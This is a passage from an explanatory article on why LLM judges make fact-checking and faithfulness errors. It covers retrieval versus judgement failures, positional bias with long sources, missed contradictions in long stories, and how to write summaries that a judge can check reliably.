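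The sufficiency check can still fail if the cut left no trace, as with Dr Osei's log cut to ten names.

### When the evidence arrives and the verdict is still wrong

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* separates search failures from judgement failures by tracking whether the evidence marked by annotators reached the judge. The study used 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, the last of which contains claims written to be difficult for fact-checking systems. The judge in the main experiments was a small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

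The first experiment made searching easy by storing little besides the marked evidence. A single search returned all the marked evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Even so, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. The judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15, and the program's validation rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

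One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

Another rule searched for verbs such as "said" and "declared", then prompted the model to check whether the evidence showed who had made the statement. It treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as a quotation because of the word "states". The rule overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. Teams that use a program to check their judge's verdict forms should therefore measure how often the program is wrong.

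In the second experiment, the same system searched the full collections, including about 5.4 million Wikipedia pages. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. Poor retrieval explains only part of the drop. On FEVER and FEVER 2.0, the judge still received complete evidence for 109 of the 128 claims that had any evidence, and it did about as well on those 128 claims as before.

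Almost all of the Wikipedia loss came from claims labelled "not enough information". The judge got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small stores and 14 with the full ones. The small stores had nothing on the subject of most of these claims, so it was easy to see that evidence was missing. The full stores contained related pages, and in 48 of its 51 errors with them, the judge answered "supported" or "refuted". Nobody checked whether the pages justified those verdicts, so some may be correct.

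If they aren't, a second judgement could create false errors of its own. Retrieving text about Dr Osei for a claim marked not addressed might lead the judge to call the claim contradicted when the text doesn't settle it. This is a reason to keep the third verdict available in the second round and to require a quotation for each contradiction.

More searching didn't solve the problem. The study also tested an agent that chose its own searches and used about nine model calls per claim, compared with one for the simple method. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent was right 54.2% of the time and the simple method 55.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

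Repeating the simple method on the full collections also changed 32 of the 293 verdicts, although the judge received the same text for all but one claim. Some error reports will therefore disappear by chance in a second judgement.

### Giving the judge the full text every time

The simplest remedy is to stop shortening the source. This removes false errors caused by gaps if the source itself is complete, but judges can make other mistakes when they have more to read.

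In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge on eight sets of summaries with human labels. The sources averaged from about 770 to 7,600 words. On five sets, they moved the most relevant document or section to the beginning, middle or end without changing anything else. On a set of news summaries, this changed the judge's balanced accuracy by up to 7.8 percentage points. On average, accuracy shifted most when the relevant text was in the middle.

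Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o averaged only 64.1% with the full input, and the news set had 90 examples, so the position effect is uncertain. The measured effect is also a poor guide to the size of the effect in current judges.

Wan and colleagues recommend checking each sentence against one document at a time and keeping its highest score. This method averaged 63.3% accuracy, and its results can't depend on the order of the documents. Accuracy fell to 57.8% when they kept the lowest score instead. Under that rule, any document that doesn't mention a fact can count against it, which produces gap errors even when the judge sees every document.

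Keeping the best score can miss a contradiction in another document, such as a later page that rules out an allergy. A claim that combines information from two pages may also fail, since neither page supports it alone.

A judge can also leave errors unreported when the text is long. Wan and Chen had a model write stories of up to 100,000 words and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to look for contradictions in them. In an early test, the judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in 20,000-word stories and 9.3 in 100,000-word ones. If the number had grown in proportion to length, it would have reached 18.5. They concluded that the judge couldn't list every contradiction in such a long text.

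Their solution was to give the judge the whole story but have it report only contradictions whose later passage fell in roughly the last 10,000 words. The earlier passage could be anywhere in the story, whereas truncation would have removed the earlier evidence. With this method, the judge reported about seven contradictions per 10,000 words in the 100,000-word stories, nearly as many in the final tenth as it had reported in whole stories. The comparison is rough because a newer version of the system wrote these stories.

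To check whether the judge could still use distant evidence, Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements, some of them about 100,000 words apart. The judge reported all 120, with 119 under the correct category. A weaker judge's detection rate had fallen from 93% in the shorter stories to 53% in the longer ones, so this ability varies between models.

The planted statements were explicit and easy to notice, so the test doesn't show how well the judge finds subtle contradictions. The test also included 24 planted pairs of statements that were consistent with each other, and the judge reported six of them as contradictions of the type being tested. The judge had the full text, so missing context can't explain these false reports.

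For a hospital letter, the equivalent method is to supply the whole patient record and ask the judge about a few claims at a time. This is probably the best choice when a strong judge is available and stored input is cheap. The team can plant known errors at different places in its own records to check that the judge finds them. If supplying the full record costs too much or the judge misses too many of these errors, retrieval is a reasonable alternative.

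### A summary made for checking

Some teams will still have to use summaries, and Wan and Chen give examples of what can go wrong when a model repeatedly rewrites one. In one story, Dr Vale was born in 1961. After many revisions, the summary gave the year as "approximately 1963", and a later chapter gave a birth date of 6 February 1963. The summary was more than 4,000 words long, so lack of space doesn't explain the change. A judge using this summary would have good reason to reject the correct claim that Dr Vale was born in 1961.

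Their own system keeps separate entries for characters, past events and unfinished parts of the plot, so the model can update one entry without rewriting the others. At 100,000 words, stories written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 7.2 reported contradictions per 10,000 words with this system and 11.8 with rewritten summaries. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 7.2 and 9.4.

Part of the improvement came from the model's ability to search earlier chapters. In a test at 20,000 words, the rate was 8.4 with the full system, 9.8 without the search tools and 10.9 with rewritten summaries. Separate entries can also preserve wrong facts as reliably as correct ones.

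These experiments tested notes that help a model write. No one seems to have tested a summary designed for an LLM judge, so the following advice is an inference from the failures described so far:

- **Keep both ends of a change.** A summary that mentions a closure should also mention the reopening, or leave out both.
- **Copy dates, names and numbers exactly.** Qualifiers such as "possible" and "most" should stay attached to the statements they limit.
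- **List the subjects that were cut.** "Patient numbers omitted" is more useful than "this summary is incomplete", because it gives the judge no reason to doubt the rest. The models in CROWN-QA handled gaps far better when the text stated its coverage outright.
- **Give page references.** A second judgement can then start from the right part of the full source.

Such a summary will be longer than an ordinary one. For one story of 110,700 words, Wan and Chen's entries came to about 18,500 words, about a sixth of its length.

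For the clinic, the summary could read: "The clinic closed on 3 March for repairs and reopened on 10 March (page 1). This summary includes every closure in the record but omits appointments and patient numbers (page 2)." Claim A still contradicts the summary. A judge no longer has reason to reject claims B and C because of the closure, and can use the page reference to find the number that distinguishes B from C.
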